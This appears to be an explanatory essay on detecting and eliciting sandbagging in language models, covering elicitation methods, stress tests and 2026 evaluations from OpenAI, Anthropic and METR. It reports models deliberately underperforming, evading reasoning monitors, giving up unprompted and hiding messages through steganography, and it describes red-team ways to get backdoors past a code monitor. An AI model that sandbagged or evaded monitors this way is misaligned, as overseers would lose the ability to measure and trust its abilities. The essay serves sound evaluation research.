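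*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison using attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between words. The researchers looked for heads whose activity became less connected to that of related heads when the model held back, then switched those heads off. In four models, this recovered more hidden skill than switching off random heads did, and it lowered honest scores by at most 1.25 percentage points. But the researchers could find these heads only because they knew when the model was being honest.

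### When good examples are what is missing

Training on good examples is still the best-tested way to bring out withheld strategies, but evaluators need a remedy precisely because they lack such examples. When nobody can write them, Taylor and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning, though a model might resist it by choosing what it attempts. If nobody can judge the results either, the evaluator has to hope that training on other tasks carries over, which it did not do with Oak.

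Methods that change a model's internal activity reduce this problem but don't remove it. Le and colleagues call the honest reference the crux, and they usually obtained it by giving the model its password, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. When they didn't use the password at all, they recovered only about 28% of the hidden skill.

Using honest answers from a safe subject doesn't fully solve this either. In Le and colleagues' main tests, the models held back on both the safe subject and the dangerous one, so the researchers could compare honest and held-back answers on the safe one. If a coding model holds back only on backdoors, the red team has no held-back answers on ordinary programming to compare with the honest ones.

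Examples from a weaker model could still help a lot with backdoors. The red team could have an older, trusted model make many attempts at each problem and keep those that work and get past the monitor. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 100 attempts per problem will produce at least one success on more than 99% of problems. For 1,000 problems, a computer can check all 100,000 attempts, and nobody has to write a backdoor by hand. The *Exploration Hacking* experiments recovered locked programming ability using a smaller model's best attempts, though that model could already solve many of the problems.

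Training on such a collection would give the coding model a reasonable starting level, which reinforcement learning could then improve, and might weaken a general habit of holding back. But the collection contains only what an older model can think of, and it may rely on one weakness in the monitor. It wouldn't include a flaw that only the new model knows about, and if the new model can tell which flaw is missing, it can keep withholding it.

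Examples from an older, weaker model are less useful for eliciting steganography. The older model writes in a different style, so even its best examples may look out of place as the newer model's work. The examples also teach only one method of hiding messages, and don't reveal any method that two copies of the newer model may already share.

To bring out that shared method, the red team would have to make the sender and the receiver slip at the same time, which would rarely happen if they slipped independently. Adding identical noise to both copies might make them slip together more often, but it could also change the sender's writing enough for the monitor to notice.

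## What does a weak result show about the model?

Suppose the software company has tried every remedy within its budget, and its attack policy still gets only 30% of its backdoors past the monitor. The model may be unable to do better, it may need a strategy it never tried in training, or it may be deliberately underperforming. These explanations predict different things about the training runs, related tasks and earlier models.

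| Explanation | Repeated training runs | Related harmless tasks | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do better | Level off near 30% each time | Weak here too | Usually somewhat worse |
| Training missed the strategy | Level off at different scores, depending on luck | Strong | One may do better by chance |
| The model held back | Stay flat, or level off at a similar score each time | Strong | May do better, unless they held back too |

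The red team can check a weak result by repeating the training with different prompts. If one run ends at 30% and another at 65%, the first run did not bring out all of the model's skill. The team can also test skills that a good backdoor requires, such as spotting subtle flaws in other people's code. A model that is poor at this is probably poor at planting backdoors too.

Neither check can establish whether the model is holding back or lacks the skill. If a strategy turns up once in a billion attempts, every run will probably miss it, and the results will look like those of a model that is holding back. A model might also be good at finding flaws but bad at hiding them, even when it tries.

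Training on related tasks before the test may not help either. In his Redwood Research essay, Clymer imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains the model on five, picked at random, and tests it on the other five. One of the ten is collusion, or secret cooperation between models. If the model holds back only on collusion, there is an even chance that it will be tested on that task without having been trained on it. The developer would then see a low score on collusion even if the training had worked perfectly on the other tasks.

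### Signs that a model is not holding back

Clymer lists three kinds of evidence that a model is not sandbagging: it cannot devise a sandbagging strategy, its scores follow the trend set by earlier models, and its strengths and weaknesses look ordinary.

In Clymer's example, a warden asks a prisoner to try to escape, to see how clever he is. Most people in the prisoner's position would immediately think of failing on purpose. When Clymer wrote the essay, he thought language models were barely capable of this kind of reasoning and probably couldn't do it reliably, although nobody had studied the question rigorously.

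This argument is much harder to make for newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes telling Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do badly on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning for signs of sandbagging caught GPT-5.6 Sol on nearly all the questions it got wrong on purpose, but caught Astra on fewer than 11%. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

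OpenAI gave Astra the idea of sandbagging, so the test doesn't show that the model would think of it or choose to do it. When OpenAI told Astra only that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it didn't try to hide what it was doing. But if Clymer is right about the prisoner, thinking of the strategy is the easy part. Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, also found that at the highest reasoning setting Astra mentioned in 50.6% of samples that it might be in an evaluation. A developer would now have to argue that such a model wouldn't hold back, which is harder than showing that it couldn't.

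Trends are more useful for some skills. If each new model has outscored the last by a steady amount, one that falls below that trend deserves suspicion. To avoid a visible dip, a model would have to work out the score the trend predicts and aim for it. Clymer thinks this would be difficult, especially for the first models to try it.

A drop in score can also have an innocent cause. Astra and a helpful-only version of it both scored 0.0% on a test of predicting which proteins bind together, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't explain the drop, but it has retired the test, partly because some unfinished versions of the model could get the number of correct answers for each question from a label in the test software.

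Models usually do better on easy problems than on hard ones, so a model that fails easy problems while solving hard ones looks odd. Weij and colleagues, whom Clymer cites, found that such patterns can make sandbagging very easy to detect. If a model holds back on only a few tasks, its poor results on them stand out, but if it holds back on many, ordinary training is more likely to remove the habit. For example, if a model held back on research in general, a whole company of engineers would be trying to make it better at research.

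### Skills with no expected level

Trends and patterns of ability are informative only if the evaluator knows roughly what score to expect. Suppose an evaluator uses earlier models and related tasks to predict a programming score of 60, with a standard deviation of 5, and the model scores 40. If the prediction is sound and its errors follow a bell curve, a model doing its best would score that low only about once in 30,000 attempts.

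Now suppose the evaluator also predicts 60 for steganography, but with a standard deviation of 30. A model doing its best would score 40 or lower about 25% of the time, so a model could hide 20 points of skill without its score looking unusual.

Predictions about steganography are likely to be this uncertain. Ordinary work rarely requires it, so there are few harmless tasks to compare it with, and a model may be much better at one method than at another. Clymer similarly says he doesn't know how well to expect models to fool probes, and that perhaps nobody would notice if they sandbagged.

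One of OpenAI's tests shows how hard such results are to interpret. Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol both smuggled the same confidential figures into their work, but Astra usually hid them less subtly. OpenAI concluded that Astra was worse at hiding the figures, not less willing. That may well be right, but if models had been improving steadily at this skill, Astra should have been better at it than the older model. Without a long record of scores on such tasks, nobody can say how unusual a decline is.

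The security company Irregular found a similar gap between skills. On one set of challenges, Astra averaged 100% at finding and exploiting flaws and 100% at attacking simulated networks, but 52% at evasion. The low evasion score could reflect a real weakness, a strategy that the testers failed to bring out, or a skill that the model withheld. The gap alone doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because there is no reason to expect the three kinds of challenge to be equally hard.

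The software company has more evidence for judging backdoors, since it can compare them with its model's ordinary programming and code review. But a backdoor's success also depends on the monitor, so whenever the company improves its monitor, scores against the old one no longer indicate how well a new model should do.

### What a stress test can confirm

A developer can also test the elicitation method on a model with a hidden skill of known level, as researchers did with the password-locked models. In Clymer's version, the developer also sets up stand-ins for the evaluation and the deployment, then checks whether the model's score in the stand-in evaluation predicts what it does in the stand-in deployment. If the prediction holds for several kinds of hidden skill and several pairs of settings, it will probably hold in the real case too.

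A test that trains a model to hide an ability and then tries to elicit it can confirm recovery only up to a level that someone has already observed. Suppose a company's best attack policy so far gets 60% of its backdoors past the monitor. The company trains a copy to hide this ability, runs its elicitation and gets back to 60%. It has recovered all the performance it knew about, but it would get the same result if the model could reach 90% with a strategy the model has never shown anyone.

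Some skills may have no observed level. Clymer gives the example of a model that keeps learning as it works. It might become able to learn over a month by practicing on tasks that take days, without any training on month-long tasks. Developers might then be unable to train the model to show this ability, and so have no demonstrated skill to hide and then recover in a stress test.

The other weaknesses of stress tests seem easier to accept. Clymer shares the worry that a model built to underperform may differ from one that holds back for its own reasons. But he thinks a few varied examples would largely answer it, especially since "do not sandbag" is a simple rule to learn, which is also a theoretical reason to expect training to work. A model might also sandbag the stress test itself. To rule that out, the developer would have to elicit the model's ability to resist elicitation, which raises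 the original problem again.

A developer can allow for error by leaving a safety margin, but a margin in risk covers a smaller error in measured skill. For the attack that needs three unnoticed actions, suppose the red team measures a 10% chance that the model goes unnoticed each time. The estimated risk is then 0.1%, a tenth of the company's 1% limit. But the true risk reaches the limit if the model can go unnoticed 21.5% of the time, since 0.215³ is about 0.01. The tenfold margin therefore protects the company only if the red team has understated the model's skill by a factor of less than about 2.2.

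### How hard does the evaluator have to search?

The strategy that works 90% of the time matters to the company only if the model could find and use it in deployment, because Clymer's definition concerns a particular deployment. The red team therefore has to search for backdoors at least as well as the model would in that deployment, but it doesn't need to find the best backdoor the model could write under any conditions.

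This is often an easier standard to meet. In deployment, unlike in reinforcement learning, the model may never find out whether the monitor noticed an attempt, and the company would probably shut the model down after a few alarms.

A standard statistical rule shows how much this helps. If something never happens in *n* independent attempts, then with 95% confidence its probability per attempt is below about 3/*n*. If the model makes *m* attempts in deployment, the chance that it happens at least once is then at most about

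3*m*/*n*

Suppose the red team makes 64,000 attempts and never sees a subtle method. If the model would make only 20 attempts in deployment before the company stopped it, its chance of finding the method is below about 0.1%. If it would make 10,000 attempts, the upper limit on that chance rises to 47%. To keep the limit at 1%, the red team must make 300 times as many attempts as the model would.

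The rule assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in deployment. If the model can already use the subtle method but deliberately withholds it, it might use the method in none of its test attempts and all of its real ones, so more test attempts would not reveal it. The secret passphrase and the undisclosed software flaw are examples of this. A strategy that training missed by chance is therefore less worrying than one the model withheld, as long as the red team has searched much harder than the model would.

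The model might also get more time in deployment than in the test. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used browser, with up to 64 subagents, copies that could work on parts of the problem. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version without some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to break into the official release. An evaluator who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. In Irregular's tests, Astra made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Irregular's tests may have differed from OpenAI's in their targets as well as in effort, but a reader who saw only Irregular's result would have underestimated the model.

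A model may also have better information in deployment than in the test. If the coding model can read the monitor's source code or records of past alarms only in deployment, it could work out a strategy there that it had no chance to find in the test. For a fair comparison, the red team would have to give the model the same information during the test.

### What companies reported in 2026

OpenAI says it tried various elicitation methods on Astra, including prompting and supporting software. It still calls its results a lower limit on the model's abilities, because more prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs might bring out more.

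For its biology tests, OpenAI also calculates what it calls a conservative upper limit by counting every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Correcting published lab procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to look up | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
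| Correcting unpublished lab procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

On the test of hands-on knowledge, the adjustment moves Astra from below the threshold to above it. This is a sensible margin, but it covers only low scores caused by refusals, which OpenAI can count because they are visible. It does not cover deliberately wrong answers, which look like any other mistake.

OpenAI also reported results for a helpful-only version on three newer tests of advanced biology. It scored about the same as the ordinary model, and neither reached any of the thresholds, so refusals probably don't explain the low scores. But OpenAI says it was difficult to set those thresholds, which it based partly on a survey of 14 experts, so here too it was unclear what level to expect.

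OpenAI came closest to measuring steganography with a test in which Astra had to solve mathematics problems secretly while doing programming work. The problems were hard enough that the model normally has to write out its reasoning to solve them. A monitor looking for unrelated mathematics detected this every time, and OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning in ordinary text.

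The most natural explanation for this result is that the model was unable to hide its work. GPT-5.6 Sol almost completely failed some problems that it usually solved when it had nothing to hide, which suggests that the hiding was hard. But OpenAI only prompted the model to hide its work, so the result can't rule out that reinforcement learning would have found a method. This limitation may not matter much if nobody trains Astra to hide its reasoning in deployment either, but it would matter if the model already knew a method and chose not to use it.

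Anthropic relies heavily on comparisons with earlier models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 explains that the company doesn't treat the model as able to help create novel chemical or biological weapons because it differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out this classification for Mythos. In July, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 similarly compared that model with Claude Fable 5.

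Such comparisons reveal sudden changes well. But if both models hold back in the same way, or the test fails to bring out the same skill in both, the newer model will look reassuringly similar to the older one.

To judge whether Opus 5.5 could take over AI research, Anthropic also looked at its own pace of development and found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. This evidence is harder for a model to distort than a test score, because the model would have to hold back in its everyday work, where engineers are trying to improve it. The software company has no similar evidence about backdoors, because its model's ordinary work shows nothing about how well the model could plant them.

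Anthropic also describes a temporarily wider safety margin for Opus 5.5, but it covers only jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), not skills that the tests may have missed.

Companies also check test transcripts for sandbagging. According to *Sandbagging*, an online summary, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 1,000 transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview from 0 to 10 for signs such as refusals and deliberate inaccuracy. Of these, 597 came from a helpful-only version working on biology tasks, where refusals are more likely to lower the test score.

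A review like this can catch a model that sandbags openly, but it may miss one that hides its sandbagging. OpenAI ran the first stage of its own monitoring system on the 400 questions that Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately answered badly, and that stage flagged almost nothing from either model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company's findings on Astra show the importance of developing audits that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

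Both companies have since released newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). The September results are therefore a guide to recent practice, but not to what the latest models can do.

### Underperformance that nobody prompted

METR has collected examples of models undermining tests, sometimes without being told to. Its dataset, MALT, contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. In 32 transcripts, a model gave up unprompted with plenty of resources left. One model had used only 50.2% of its token budget, the amount of text it could process, when it wrote that it couldn't reach the required accuracy. People and other models had completed the same task.

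All three explanations could fit that case. The model may have lacked the skill, failed to think of the right approach, or stopped trying on purpose. METR warns that models may behave this way for entirely benign reasons, and it found no unprompted examples of the most severe kinds of sandbagging. The 32 cases are also weak evidence of how often models give up, since METR chose many of the transcripts for review because they looked unusual.

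METR tested how well monitors detect sandbagging, but had to create most of its examples by instructing a model to underperform. The best monitor caught 78% of the sandbagging at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless transcripts. Monitors did worse when they couldn't read the model's reasoning. The 78% may overstate how well monitors would catch real sandbagging, since METR says many of the prompted examples are obvious and that real sandbagging could be much subtler.

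The lack of severe unprompted cases is mildly reassuring about the models in the dataset but is weak evidence about newer ones. METR's best monitor was GPT-5, released in August 2025, and METR used an even older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to produce the prompted sandbagging. METR notes that a model could sandbag by imitating a weaker one, which might be impossible to notice in a single transcript. It suggests comparing a model's performance across tasks and looking at trends, which would help more with programming than with steganography.
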